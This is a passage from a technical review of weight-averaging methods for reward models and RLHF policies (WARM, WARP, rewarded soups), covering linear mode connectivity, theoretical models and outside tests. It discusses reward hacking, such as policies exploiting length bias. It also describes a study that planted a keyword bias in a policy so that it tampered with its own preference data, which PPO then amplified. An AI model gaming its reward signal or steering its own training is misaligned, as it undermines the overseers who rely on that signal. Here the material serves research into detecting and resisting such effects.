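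Fine-tuning is similar, except that the task changes at the split. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned image classifiers pre-trained on ImageNet to classify photographs and drawings and to detect signs of disease in chest X-rays. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned copies of the same pre-trained model, but clear barriers between networks trained on the new tasks from scratch, even when those networks started from identical random weights.

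The weights of the fine-tuned copies were also closer together. On photographs, they were 193 apart, compared with 815 for two networks trained from scratch. On chest X-rays, the difference was much smaller (200 compared with 255), so distance alone may not reliably indicate connectivity.

These distances also give a rough estimate of the angle between two task vectors. If both vectors have length L and their end points are a distance D apart, then cos Ω = 1 − D² / (2L²). The angle is about 50° for the X-rays and 68° to 72° for the other three image sets. WARP's policies, at nearly 90°, are therefore further apart in direction than the models in this original measurement, so the result for supervised image classifiers may not hold for them.

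Starting from the same pre-trained model also has a drawback. Neyshabur and colleagues found that two fine-tuned copies of one such model made similar mistakes, more so than networks trained from scratch. This fits the finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that reward models with the same pre-training overrate the same answers, which limits the errors that averaging can correct.

### WARM's curves for reward models

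Ramé and colleagues tested the strict inequality on reward models for summaries, using their 92,000 comparisons of summaries written by PaLM-XS models. They drew curves for four pairs:

- two checkpoints from one run, after 8,000 and 10,000 steps
- two runs with the same settings but different data orders
- two runs with different learning rates, 0.0001 and 0.00004
- two runs that started from different SFT checkpoints (Baklava)

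In all four cases, the averaged models were more accurate than the interpolation between their parents' accuracies, and the gain was smallest when the parents were two checkpoints from the same run. All accuracies in these plots lie between about 75.8% and 76.5%, so no averaged model can have gained more than about 0.7 percentage points over a parent.

The narrow range also makes the looser definition useless here. The plotted scores span just over a third of the two-point margin that Frankle and colleagues allowed, so no drop between them could exceed it.

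In the experiment with flipped labels, the inequality held on some data and failed on other data for the same pair of reward models. The averaged model scored above the interpolation between the two models' scores on the correctly labelled training pairs, the held-out pairs and the summaries by PaLM-XS, but below it on training pairs with wrong labels. The lower score is desirable, since agreeing with a wrong label is a fault, but it shows that whether two networks are linearly connected depends on the data used to test them.

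### Rewarded soups

Policies are a harder test, especially if each run pursues a different goal. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one policy per reward from a shared starting model and then mixed the policies' weights. A user who cares mostly about factual accuracy can give more weight to the policy trained for that, without any new training. For the mixing to work, they assumed that for every reward R_k and every choice of shares λ_i

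R_k(Σ_i λ_i · θ_i) ≥ Σ_i λ_i · R_k(θ_i)

This is WARM's inequality with rewards in place of accuracy. It was stated as a working hypothesis, because no theory guarantees it in general, and was tested by experiment.

The language experiments used LLaMA-7B, trained with PPO to summarise news and Reddit posts, answer technical questions, write film reviews and act as an assistant. Other experiments covered captioning images, generating images, answering questions about images, finding objects in images, and teaching a simulated humanoid to walk. The main baseline was multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), which mixes the *rewards* and trains a new policy for each mixture. The table compares the two fronts. Any numbers in it are the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

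| Task | Rewards | Mixed weights against MORL |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Completeness, factuality | Somewhat worse (0.367 against 0.340) |
| Reddit summaries | Completeness, factuality | Slightly better (1.176 against 1.186) |
| Image captions | Two measures of word overlap | Equal (both 0.140) |
| Image generation | Two models of aesthetic taste | Better |
| Humanoid walking | Speed, with and without a charge for effort | Slightly worse |

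Mixing weights came close to MORL throughout and beat it in two of the five comparisons, with only two training runs. MORL needs another run for every trade-off a user might want.

The language results are weaker evidence for the inequality than they look. Rame and colleagues plotted one reward against the other and treated a front above the straight line between the two policies as confirmation. Suppose the first policy scores 1 and 0 on the two rewards, the second scores 0 and 1, and an equal mix scores 0.4 and 0.9. The mix lies well above the straight line, but its first reward is below the 0.5 needed to satisfy the inequality. Checking the inequality requires a separate curve for each reward against λ. Rame and colleagues show such curves for image captions, where one training reward changed about linearly and the other followed a curve.

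The language policies also differed from their starting model only by low-rank LoRA updates, which may have made them easier to average than fully fine-tuned policies. The same reward models used to train the policies also scored them on the language tasks, so these experiments provide little evidence about reward hacking.

### Text classifiers in separate basins

Shared pre-training does not always lead to LMC. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned as text classifiers. On each task, the copies differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the data.

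One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A model can do well on ordinary test data with the crude rule that a sentence follows if it uses the same words. The rule fails on "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog", and a diagnostic set of such cases shows which models rely on it. Models that relied on the rule were well connected to each other, as were models that did not. But when the line joined a model from one group to a model from the other, loss on *ordinary* test data rose in the middle and accuracy fell.

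Juneja and colleagues describe the groups as separate basins, regions of low loss with higher loss between them. They identified the groups without using the diagnostic set by measuring the convexity gap, the highest barrier on any segment of the line between two models. This measure detects rises in loss that a barrier measured from end to end can miss. Groups based on this gap predicted which models would fail on the diagnostic set. Longer training did not bring the groups together, since models deep inside either group only moved closer to its centre. A search for a better matching of the hidden units found nothing to reorder, so permutation symmetry probably does not cause the separation.

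A reward model is also a fine-tuned text classifier, and some runs might learn a crude rule such as "longer is better" while others don't. If so, the average of their weights could fall on a loss barrier between them. WARM removes one of the two sources of variation in the BERT experiment by starting all its runs from the same probed last layer. Averages of up to ten of its reward models stayed accurate, so those ten were probably all in one basin, but other data or another pre-trained model could give a different result.

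Two reward models that have both learned to score longer responses higher would probably pass the linear connectivity test easily, as the word-matching BERT models did. When Juneja and colleagues interpolated between those BERT models, loss on the diagnostic set improved, but accuracy did not consistently improve. Linear connectivity is therefore a sign that two models work in similar ways, whether or not those ways are good.

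### Models that have moved further

Long reinforcement-learning runs and high learning rates can move policies further from their shared initialization, and LMC might then no longer hold. Two recent studies are relevant, though neither varies run length or learning rate with everything else fixed.

In *The Thinking Spectrum*, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) linearly interpolated between the weights of the released instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of two Qwen3 models. The distance between the two versions was 7.9% of the length of the instruction-tuned model's weight vector at 4 billion parameters and 3.8% at 30 billion, compared with about 0.6% for two pairs of models that others had merged successfully. None of the interpolated models collapsed, although Lan and colleagues had expected trouble at such distances.

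Reasoning accuracy, however, changed little while the reasoning model's share was small and then jumped, typically at shares between 0.6 and 0.7. With the 30-billion-parameter model, most of the gain on one mathematics competition came between 0.60 and 0.63, while on the hardest competition the improvement began only around 0.69. Just before such a jump, accuracy lies below the straight line between the two original models' scores, so the strict inequality probably fails there, even though every mix is a usable model.

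Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared GRPO with evolution strategies for training Qwen3-4B on four tasks in turn. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt against each other. Evolution strategies make random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. The two task vectors were nearly orthogonal, yet there was no significant accuracy barrier between the two models at any stage of training. So LMC can hold even when task vectors are nearly orthogonal, as they are in WARP.

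But the GRPO run was small, with 200 training examples per task, and its final task vector had a length of 1.84, against 173 for evolution strategies. Moving along the line from the evolution strategies policy to the GRPO policy therefore consists almost entirely of shrinking the larger vector. This is a weaker test than a line between two policies that have both moved far from the starting model. Hoy and colleagues also tried only three mixes between the ends, at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so a jump like the one between 0.6 and 0.7 would fall between two of them.

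WARP offers some evidence on longer runs, since its merged policies had the highest reward after 9,000 steps, the longest training Ramé and colleagues tried. But this was the proxy reward, so the result cannot rule out a barrier in other abilities.

### What a connected line can explain

Linear mode connectivity (LMC) explains why averaging weights can preserve a network's performance. This is not guaranteed, since averaging two image classifiers trained from the same random initialization can produce a model that performs no better than chance. Claims about how averaging affects the alignment tax and reward hacking in RLHF go beyond preserving performance, and each needs its own evidence.

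For the alignment tax, suppose the strict inequality holds for both the reward and an ability the model had before RLHF, on the line between the weights of the SFT model and the trained policy. A mix with η = 0.5 then keeps at least half the gain in reward and recovers at least half the lost ability. On a plot of reward against ability, the mixes lie on or above the straight line between the two models. Stopping training early also gives a series of compromises between reward and ability, and LMC does not imply that these are worse than the mixes. Only direct comparisons, like those by Lin and colleagues, can show whether they are.

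LMC may even make weight averaging preserve reward hacking. If two policies both earn a high proxy reward by writing needlessly long answers, the inequality for the proxy reward implies that their mix will earn a high proxy reward too, but implies nothing about its control reward.

LMC also does not explain why an averaged model should be better than both of the models it combines. Neyshabur and colleagues suggest that the averaged model may generalise better because it lies nearer the centre of a basin, but this is an additional hypothesis about the shape of the basin.

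Two models can also be linearly connected for most abilities but not all, as in Hu and colleagues' merges of the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3 12B. The table compares each score of their η = 0.9 merge with the value interpolated between the two models' scores. Hu and colleagues mixed the weights along an arc, but for this model a straight line gave nearly the same scores.

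| Test | Interpolated score | Measured score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 40.1 | 41.4 | +1.3 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 71.3 | 76.2 | +4.9 |
| MATH, competition problems | 51.9 | 55.1 | +3.2 |
| ToxiGen, avoiding toxic content | 82.1 | 58.2 | −23.9 |

The mix satisfies the strict inequality on three tests and misses it by 24 points on the fourth, ToxiGen. Its ToxiGen score is still higher than the pre-trained model's 43.2, so checking only for scores below those of both endpoint models would not reveal the drop. An average over many tests can also hide it. With twelve equally weighted tests, a 24-point drop on one lowers the average by two points, about the tolerance Frankle and colleagues used for noise.

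Some dips come mainly from formatting problems. Lan and colleagues found that certain mixes did worse at creative writing while their scores on science questions held steady. The texts mainly suffered from inconsistent formatting, including stray markers from the reasoning model, and human readers did not find the writing itself worse.

### Checking a line for barriers

The check needs no training. For each ability k, evaluate the two ends and several mixes, and compute

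d_k(λ) = S_k(θ_λ) − (1 − λ) · S_k(θ_A) − λ · S_k(θ_B)

where S_k is the score, with higher values better. A clearly negative d_k is a dip. The same steps of 0.1 as for choosing η will usually do, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) uses them to measure the accuracy of image models, but Lan and colleagues needed steps of 0.01 to locate their jumps.

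Each ability needs its own curve and enough test questions. Near 50% accuracy, a test with 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, and one with 30 questions has a standard error of about 9 points. Chance will also produce some dips. Nine mixes on five tests make 45 comparisons, and if the true scores lay on the straight line, about one comparison would fall more than two standard errors below it. A real barrier should usually appear again on fresh questions.

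With three or more models, checking each pair of models is not enough. Juneja and colleagues found higher loss in the middle of the triangle between three models than along some of its edges, so developers need to test the specific average they plan to use. For a merged reward model, it makes sense to measure accuracy separately on preference pairs where people chose the longer answer and on those where they chose the shorter one. A model that has learned to favour length can have high accuracy overall and still do badly on the second group.

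## Theoretical models of why averaging helps

Linear mode connectivity can explain why a merged network still works, but not why it should outperform the networks it combines. The papers on averaging offer four explanations for the improvement. Averaging may cancel independent errors, suppress features that few runs learned, pool the features of different models, or reduce KL by a larger proportion than it reduces reward. Each explanation depends on strong assumptions, and the two about features give conflicting predictions for a feature that only one model has learned.

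### Cancelling independent errors

Suppose M reward models each score an answer with a random error of variance v, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of their mean score then has variance

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ) / M)

Averaging six models with independent errors reduces the error variance to a sixth of a single model's variance, v. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the reduction is only 17%, and adding more models cannot bring the variance below 0.8 · v.

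Variance matters for reward hacking because optimisation favours answers whose errors raise their scores. If the scores of 1,000 equally good answers contain independent, normally distributed errors, the highest-scoring answer is overrated by 3.2 standard deviations on average. Averaging six reward models with independent errors reduces this to 1.3 standard deviations of a single model's error, but if the models' errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 3.0.

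These figures describe a prediction ensemble. They carry over to a weight average only if the merged network gives nearly the same outputs as the ensemble, which Rame and colleagues prove for nearby weights in the appendix to *Rewarded soups*. Let Δ = θ_B − θ_A be the difference between two networks, and let θ_λ = θ_A + λ · Δ be the mix. A first-order Taylor expansion around the mix gives

f(θ_A) ≈ f(θ_λ) − λ · ∇f · Δ

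f(θ_B) ≈ f(θ_λ) + (1 − λ) · ∇f · Δ

The ensemble adds 1 − λ times the first line to λ times the second. The two terms with ∇f cancel, leaving f(θ_λ), the output of the merged network. The error is of the order of the squared distance between the weights. Carrying the expansion one term further shows what the proof leaves out:

ensemble − weight average ≈ ½ · λ · (1 − λ) · ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. For the earlier one-unit network with positive input weights, this formula gives the gap exactly.

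The approximation fails when the weights are far apart, or when the output curves sharply or has a kink between them, such as the point where a hidden unit switches off. The lemma does not specify how far apart the weights can be before this happens. Rame and colleagues worried that longer training would move the weights too far apart, so they doubled the number of training steps for news summaries and image captions. The mixed policies still gave good compromises between the rewards.

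In the WARM experiments, averaged weights and ensembles had similar accuracy on unfamiliar summaries, as the first-order expansion predicts. But approximating an ensemble doesn't explain why WARM consistently beat the ensemble with two models. Any such advantage must come from the terms that the expansion leaves out.

### Suppressing features that few runs learned

In the WARM paper, Ramé and colleagues propose an explanation for that advantage. They replace the reward model with a two-layer classifier that predicts a label y of +1 or −1. The input contains F features, represented by orthogonal vectors z₁ to z_F, and each feature indicates the correct label with a little noise.

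The first layer selects features. A run learns feature j with probability p_j and otherwise ignores it. The last layer gives weight to exactly the features that the first layer selected. A feature therefore affects the output only if the first layer passes it on and the last layer uses it. Within a single run, either both happen or neither does.

Now combine a very large number of runs. The two methods give

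ensemble → y · Σ_j p_j · |z_j|²

weight average → y · Σ_j p_j² · |z_j|²

In the ensemble, a feature counts in proportion to p_j, the share of runs that learned it. In the weight-averaged network, the first and last layers each scale the feature by p_j, so its coefficient is p_j². For two features of equal size with p = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the more common one counts 9 times as much as the other in the ensemble and 81 times as much in the weight average.

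WARM never merges more than ten models, so the limit overstates the effect. The paper does not give a formula for finite M, but one follows from its assumptions. Among M runs, the share that learned a feature has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/M. The weight average uses the square of that share, and the expected square is

p² + p(1 − p) / M

| Models averaged | Coefficient at p = 0.9 | Coefficient at p = 0.1 | Ratio |
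|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.855 | 0.055 | about 16 |
| 6 | 0.825 | 0.025 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.819 | 0.019 | about 43 |
| No limit | 0.810 | 0.010 | 81 |

An ensemble's ratio of expected coefficients stays at 9 regardless of the number of models, M. If the rare features are mostly harmful, WARM's advantage over an ensemble of equal size should therefore grow with M.

A small example shows how this could reduce the memorising of wrong labels. Two reward models are trained on a pair with a flipped label. Both have learned a general feature that favours the better answer with strength 1, but one has also memorised the pair, which adds a push of strength 3 towards the worse answer. That model scores the pair at 1 − 3 = −2, and the other scores it at +1. Ensembling the two halves the memorised push, giving 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which still favours the worse answer. Averaging their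 weights quarters the push, giving 1 − 0.75 = +0.25, which favours the better answer.

This matches the experiment with flipped labels, where averaged weights agreed with fewer wrong labels than the ensemble did. It could also explain why the averaged weights fitted the correct training labels slightly less well, since a network may get some difficult pairs right only by memorising them.

An error that every run learns has p = 1, so its coefficient is 1 under both methods. It can even become more important relative to useful features that fewer runs learn. Suppose every run learns that longer is better, while only 30% learn an equally strong and useful feature, such as whether a summary contradicts its source. The length rule then counts 3.3 times as much as the useful feature in a large ensemble, and 11 times as much in a large weight average. Ramé and colleagues describe the features common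 to all runs as the ones that generalise, but a feature's coefficient depends only on how often runs learn it, not on whether it is right.

They also remark that with L layers instead of two, the coefficient would become p^L. This is hard to accept literally. With ten layers, a feature that 90% of runs learn would keep only 35% of its strength, and one that half the runs learn would keep 0.1%. Averaged reward models should then do much worse than ensembles on correctly labelled training pairs, but the measured difference was slight. This is probably because fine-tuned reward models share most of their features from pre-training, whereas the theory assumes that each run learns a feature either completely or not at all.

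The WARM paper also argues that averaging reward models' weights could make reinforcement learning more stable. A reward that depends less on rare features should change less when the text changes slightly, and earlier research found that policies learn better from smooth rewards. This benefit is plausible, but the two-layer calculation does not establish it.

### Pooling the features of two models

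Lin and colleagues use nearly the same classifier to explain why averaging reduces the alignment tax, but in their account the features that only one model has learned help. Both papers adapt an earlier framework for classifiers applied to unfamiliar data.

This setup has two tasks, a and b, each with K classes and its own model. Each model uses n features, and the two models share n_o of them. The features are weak, meaning that each one fails with probability q and then points to a random class. (The paper's symbol for this probability is p, which is unrelated to the p in WARM.) Lin and colleagues measure the benefit of averaging as the mean of the merged model's gain over model a on task a and its gain over model b on task b.

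They compare two extreme cases. If the tasks have no classes in common, they find a benefit of zero, because model b's last layer has no weights for the classes of task a. If the tasks have the same classes, model b's features can help with task a. Proposition 5.1 gives the difference in benefit between the two cases as

F( √2 · (1 − q) · n / √(n + n_o) ) − F( (1 − q) · √n )

F is an increasing function that turns the strength of the evidence into an accuracy. It is the probability that a random vector from a normal distribution, centred on the given value, has only positive components, meaning that the right class beats every wrong one. The two arguments differ by the factor

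√( 2n / (n + n_o) )

With n = 20 and n_o = 5, the factor is √1.6, or about 1.26. It rises to 1.41 if the models share no features and falls to 1 if they use the same ones. Averaging is like taking a vote among unreliable witnesses, where adding new witnesses helps more than hearing the same ones again.

The printed formula appears to describe an ensemble, though, and not a weight average. In this framework, the strength of the evidence is 1 − q times the sum of the features' coefficients, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. An ensemble gives each shared feature a coefficient of 1 and each unshared one ½. With 5 shared and 30 unshared features, this yields

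(5 + 15) / √(5 + 7.5) = 5.66

compared with √20 = 4.47 for a single model, which is the factor of 1.26. But the paper defines model averaging as averaging both layers, so an unshared feature gets ½ from each layer and ends up with ¼, as in WARM. The strength is then

(5 + 7.5) / √(5 + 1.875) = 4.77

and the factor is only 1.07. The proof for unrelated tasks has a similar gap, because it drops the terms in which one model's last layer reads features that the other model selected.

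Suppose there are two classes and each feature indicates the right one 60% of the time. Under the normal approximation, a single model is right about 82% of the time, the ensemble 88% and the weight average 83%. Under the corrected formula, the weight average is slightly less accurate than a single model if the models share more than half of their features but not all. The correction still supports the idea that diverse features help, but it removes most of the predicted gain from averaging *weights*.

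Lin and colleagues then apply the proposition to a transformer by analogy. The SFT model corresponds to model a, with the older abilities as its task, and the policy after RLHF corresponds to model b, with the reward as its task. They argue that the two tasks are similar at the lower layers, since better word representations help with both, and less similar at the higher layers. Averaging the lower layers should therefore help both tasks, and it did when they averaged only the first eight layers of OpenLLaMA-3B.

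The analogy has two weak points. First, the policy starts out as a copy of the SFT model, so the two probably share most of their features, and the theory predicts little benefit in that case. Second, the theory contains no trade-off. For unrelated tasks, it predicts that averaging leaves both accuracies unchanged, whereas averaging the middle or upper layers of the real model improved older abilities but lowered reward. The theory therefore cannot explain how to balance reward against the alignment tax. It also covers only averaging in equal shares, so it cannot help choose η.

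### Why KL can fall faster than reward

The appendix to the WARP paper asks what happens to KL and reward on the line from the SFT model to a trained policy. Ramé and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is a linear regime, in which the network's predictions change in proportion to its weights. From this they conclude that the interpolated policy π_η behaves like a mixture of the two policies' probabilities. Since KL is a convex function,

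KL(π_η ‖ π_sft) ≤ η · KL(π ‖ π_sft)

The second assumption is that the reward of the mix is at least the interpolated reward:

r(π_η) ≥ (1 − η) · r(π_sft) + η · r(π)

Together, the two inequalities place every interpolated policy on or above the straight line between the two models on a plot of reward against KL. The paper calls this Pareto optimality, but the result is much weaker because it compares the policies only with that line. The inequality for reward is also assumed from measurements of WARP's own policies, so the argument does not explain why that inequality holds.

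A developer could reach the straight line without merging weights by flipping a weighted coin for each prompt, answering with the trained policy with probability η and with the SFT model otherwise. This is exactly the mixture of probabilities in the argument, so its expected reward is the interpolated reward and its KL satisfies the bound. If the linear regime held in this form, the reward of the merged policies would also change along a straight line. The measured reward follows a curve above that line, so merging weights has an effect that mixing probabilities cannot produce.

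The mixture also explains very little of the drop in KL. An equal mixture of two policies has a KL at most log 2, or 0.69, below their mean KL. If two trained policies each have a KL of 100 from the SFT model, their equal mixture has a KL of at least 99.3. WARP, however, measured a significant drop in KL from taking the plain mean of two policies' weights.

A local approximation does better. KL is zero at the SFT model and cannot be negative, so its slope there is zero and its first change is quadratic. The reward usually has a slope at that point, since otherwise training would have nothing to follow. For a task vector τ and small η,

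KL ≈ ½ · η² · τᵀGτ

reward gain ≈ η · g · τ

where g is the gradient of the reward and G describes how KL curves. At η = 0.5, the policy keeps half of the reward gain but only a quarter of the KL. At WARP's default of η = 0.3, it keeps 30% of the gain and 9% of the KL.

Under the same approximation, if two equally good policies have task vectors of equal length whose effects on KL do not overlap, the plain mean of their weights has the same reward as either policy and half the KL. SLERP multiplies the merged task vector by 1.41, which restores the KL to its original level and raises the reward gain by 41%. The differences between the two merging rules in the WARP experiments are in the predicted direction.

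However, the quadratic form does not fit WARP's measurements over the whole line, where KL was almost linear in η. One possible reason is that probabilities have an upper limit. Suppose the SFT model gives an answer a probability of 1%, the trained policy gives it 99.99%, and the network's raw output scores change linearly with η. Halfway along, the answer already has a probability of 91%, and KL is at 84% of its final value instead of the quarter expected from the quadratic form. This also exceeds the bound η · KL, which is half the final value at that point, so linear output scores do not guarantee the bound. A long answer contains many tokens, some near the probability limit and some far from it, and the sum of their KL contributions could look almost linear.

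### Interpolation as a stronger KL penalty

If the log-probabilities of whole answers change linearly with η, the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives a simple result that does not appear in the WARP paper. A perfectly trained policy with a fixed SFT reference is proportional to π_sft · exp(r/β). Interpolating its log-probabilities with those of the SFT model gives

π_η proportional to π_sft · exp(η · r / β)

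which is the perfectly trained policy for a penalty of β/η. Setting η = 0.5 has the same effect as doubling β.

The interpolated policy then lies exactly on the best possible front of reward against KL, so interpolation cannot beat perfect training. The experiments compare it with real training runs, which it can beat because they stop early, get stuck or pick up changes that add KL without reward. The equivalence is only approximate because real networks combine scores token by token.

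This result is discouraging for reward hacking because it implies that interpolation, like the KL penalty, limits real improvements as well as exploits. To do better than the penalty, interpolation would have to remove exploits faster than improvements, and nothing in this calculation suggests that it does.

### Quadratic rewards and the alignment tax

The local approximation expands the reward around the SFT model, where training begins. Rame and colleagues instead expand each reward around the point where training ends. In the simplest version, a reward peaks at the weights of the policy trained for it and falls with the squared distance from them, equally fast in every direction. The best policy for any weighted sum of two such rewards then lies on the straight line between the two trained policies.

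This model was developed for policies with different rewards, but it also gives a simple picture of the alignment tax. If the older abilities peak at the SFT model and the reward peaks at the policy after RLHF, a mix with weight η on the RLHF policy keeps 1 − (1 − η)² of the reward gain and suffers η² of the ability loss. At η = 0.8, it keeps 96% of the gain and recovers 36% of the loss. At η = 0.5, both figures are 75%. The first steps back from the fully trained policy lose little reward because the reward is flat near its peak.

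The table compares the predictions at η = 0.5 with WARP's measurements. The coin-flip row is for a policy with a KL of 100 from the SFT model.

| Assumption | Share of reward gain kept | Share of KL kept |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip between the two models | 50% | 49–50% |
| Local approximation around the SFT model | 50% | 25% |
| Reward peaks at the trained policy, KL quadratic | 75% | 25% |
| Measured in the WARP experiments | More than 50% | About 50% |

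No row matches on both counts. WARP's advantage over the straight line seems to come mostly from the reward flattening and much less from KL falling rapidly, although the usual explanation emphasizes KL.

Rame and colleagues also treat the case in which the rewards fall at different speeds in different directions. Let m be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures in any one direction. If both rewards matter equally and each drops by the same amount D at the other policy, the best mix on the line falls short of the best possible policy by at most

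¼ · ( (m − 1) / (m + 1) )² · D

This is 2.8% of D for m = 2 and 17% for m = 10. The shortfall arises because the same coefficient applies to every weight in the network. Weights that barely affect the reward but strongly affect an older ability are best kept close to their SFT values, and weights with the opposite pattern are best kept close to their RLHF values. This model justifies HMA's separate coefficients more directly than Proposition 5.1 does, because it includes the trade-off that HMA manages. But it cannot explain why averaging the input layers raised the reward, because in this model the reward peaks at the fully trained policy.

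The bound loosens when two rewards conflict, and experiments with rewarded soups show a similar pattern. Mixing weights compared well with training on mixed rewards when the rewards were similar, such as two measures of word overlap for captions. It did worse with METEOR, a caption metric whose optimisation lowered the other scores, and with an image-safety reward that conflicted with image quality. If older abilities conflict with the reward in the same way, averaging should help least where the alignment tax is most severe.

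### Testing the feature theories against each other

According to WARM, averaging weights works better than an ensemble because it gives a lower coefficient to features that the models don't share. Lin and colleagues argue that this lower coefficient discards useful evidence. Both explanations can be right about different features, depending on whether the unshared ones are mostly noise or mostly knowledge.

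For reward models, the flipped-label experiment favours the view that unshared features are mostly noise, since averaged weights equalled or beat the ensemble on pairs outside the training set. But the experiment added random label errors, which ensured that each run had many useless features to memorise. A better test would use clean labels and compare ensembles and weight averages of two, six and ten models. As the number of models M grows, the weight average should improve relative to the ensemble if unshared features are mostly noise, and worsen relative to it if they are mostly knowledge.

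The layer experiment does not test Proposition 5.1 as closely, because Lin and colleagues did not measure how many features the RLHF and SFT models share. One could train several RLHF policies that share different numbers of features with the SFT model, average only the input layers, and check whether policies that share fewer features gain more. An explanation based on noise in the weights would not require that relationship.

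Both feature theories describe linear classifiers with orthogonal features and a fixed set of examples. This is a tolerable approximation of a reward model, which learns from fixed preference pairs, but a poor one of a policy, which is a deep transformer that generates its own training examples. When some of a policy's answers exploit an error in the reward model, training makes such answers more frequent, and the next updates reinforce them further. A feature's probability p of being learned then depends on how much reward it brings, so high-reward exploits may have a p close to 1 in every run, in which case averaging has no effect on them.

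## Tests by other research groups

The feature theories predict that averaging cannot weaken an error that every reward model learns. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately created such an error and tested WARM against it. They did not develop WARM or either of the two methods they compared it with. Other outside results for WARM come from a group that uses it as a baseline for its own methods. For WARP, outside groups have tested only related ideas.

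### A bias built into the preference data

Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to link the quality of its answers to a harmless quirk. When a prompt contained "can you", the model gave either a helpful and safe answer that kept mentioning "AI" or an unhelpful or harmful answer that did not mention it, with roughly equal probability.

They then put this model through ordinary RLHF. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41.21% of the pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.12%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the keyword itself, since it chose the answer without it 79.4% of the time when two answers had similar content. Human raters produced nearly the same imbalance in a survey of 993 prompts (36.05% against 1.31%).

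A single reward model trained on these pairs preferred the version with the keyword in 76.9% of 1,000 matched pairs, which were written to differ only in whether they mentioned AI. PPO with this reward model raised the share of answers containing the keyword from 19% to 100%.

The team repeated the experiment with WARM and two other methods designed to resist reward hacking. InfoRM limits the information in the reward model's internal representation so that it keeps mainly what predicts preferences. RRM adds training pairs whose rejected answer was written for a different prompt, which should stop the reward model from relying on features unrelated to the prompt.

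| Reward model | Prefers the keyword in matched pairs | Highest share of answers with the keyword under PPO | Win rate reached against the initial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% | above 90% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% | 64% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% | 70% |

The share of answers containing the keyword rose with all three methods, and fastest with WARM. With 500 prompts, the standard error is about two percentage points for shares near 60%, so sampling error cannot explain the gap between WARM and the other two methods. WARM also had the highest win rate, so a developer who looked only at win rates would have chosen it.

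Part of the lower bias of InfoRM and RRM may come from slower learning, since their policies also improved less. Comparing the three methods at the same win rate would show how much. In describing the WARM baseline, Hahm and colleagues do not say how many reward models (M) they averaged, so the effect of a larger M remains unknown.

### Why averaging preserves the bias

When exactly one answer in a preference pair mentions AI, that answer is the preferred one in 99.7% of cases. This pattern stays the same when the data order, learning rate or dropout changes between runs, so practically every run will learn it. In the terms of the WARM theory, the keyword has a p close to 1, so squaring p barely reduces it. By contrast, the randomly flipped labels in the original WARM experiments contained no pattern for the runs to share.

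This explains why WARM kept the preference for the keyword, but not why it preferred the keyword more often than a single reward model did. The reason may be that the score gap between answers with and without the keyword varied less from pair to pair with WARM. The average gap in the matched pairs was similar, at 0.61 points for the single model and 0.64 for WARM, with the keyword answers scoring higher. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the single model's preference rate of 76.9% means that its average gap is 0.74 standard deviations, and WARM's rate of 96.8% means that its average gap is 1.85 standard deviations. Relative to the average gap, the variation is therefore about 2.5 times smaller with WARM.

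This could happen if the averaged models score the keyword similarly but differ on everything else. Averaging cancels much of the difference, so the keyword decides more of the pairs. With six models whose errors were independent, averaging would shrink the standard deviation of the error by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. On better data, the same cancellation helps, because the models' scores mostly have quality in common. This explanation is a conjecture, and scoring the matched pairs with each model separately would test it.

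Best-of-N sampling showed almost no difference between the methods. All four reward models (the single model, WARM, InfoRM and RRM) scored the policy's own answers 2.1 to 2.3 standard deviations higher when they contained the keyword. Most of that gap reflects quality, since the single model's gap was 8.5 points on these answers, compared with 0.61 in the matched pairs.

Hahm and colleagues confirmed the point with four public reward models trained on other data. These models preferred the answer with the keyword in only 13% to 30% of matched pairs, yet best-of-N still selected more answers with the keyword as N grew. This will happen with a reward model that scores good answers higher, as long as the policy's good answers are the ones that mention AI. The best-of-N result is therefore weak evidence against WARM. PPO is the better test because further training can in principle teach a policy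 to write good answers without the keyword, if the reward model rewards them.

### Shared data and shared pre-training

Combining reward models from different pre-training runs helped the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues, but WARM cannot combine such models. Doing so probably would not have worked against the keyword bias anyway.

In another experiment, Hahm and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on the same tampered pairs. They then used PPO to train policies that also started from Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, neither of which had learned to link the keyword to quality. At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, the share of answers with the keyword rose from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama. If this test also used 500 prompts, the increase is about five standard errors for Qwen and just under two for Llama. The two reward models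 seem to have learned the same bias from the same data despite their different pre-training, so an ensemble of them would probably keep it.

These increases are much smaller than the rise from 19% to 100% in the main experiment, so most of that rise depended on a policy built to link the keyword to quality. When Hahm and colleagues removed the link, best-of-N no longer increased the bias. They leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. If they do, a small share of biased preference pairs may be enough to increase the bias, because it grew in best-of-N tests once 5% of the pairs favoured the keyword.

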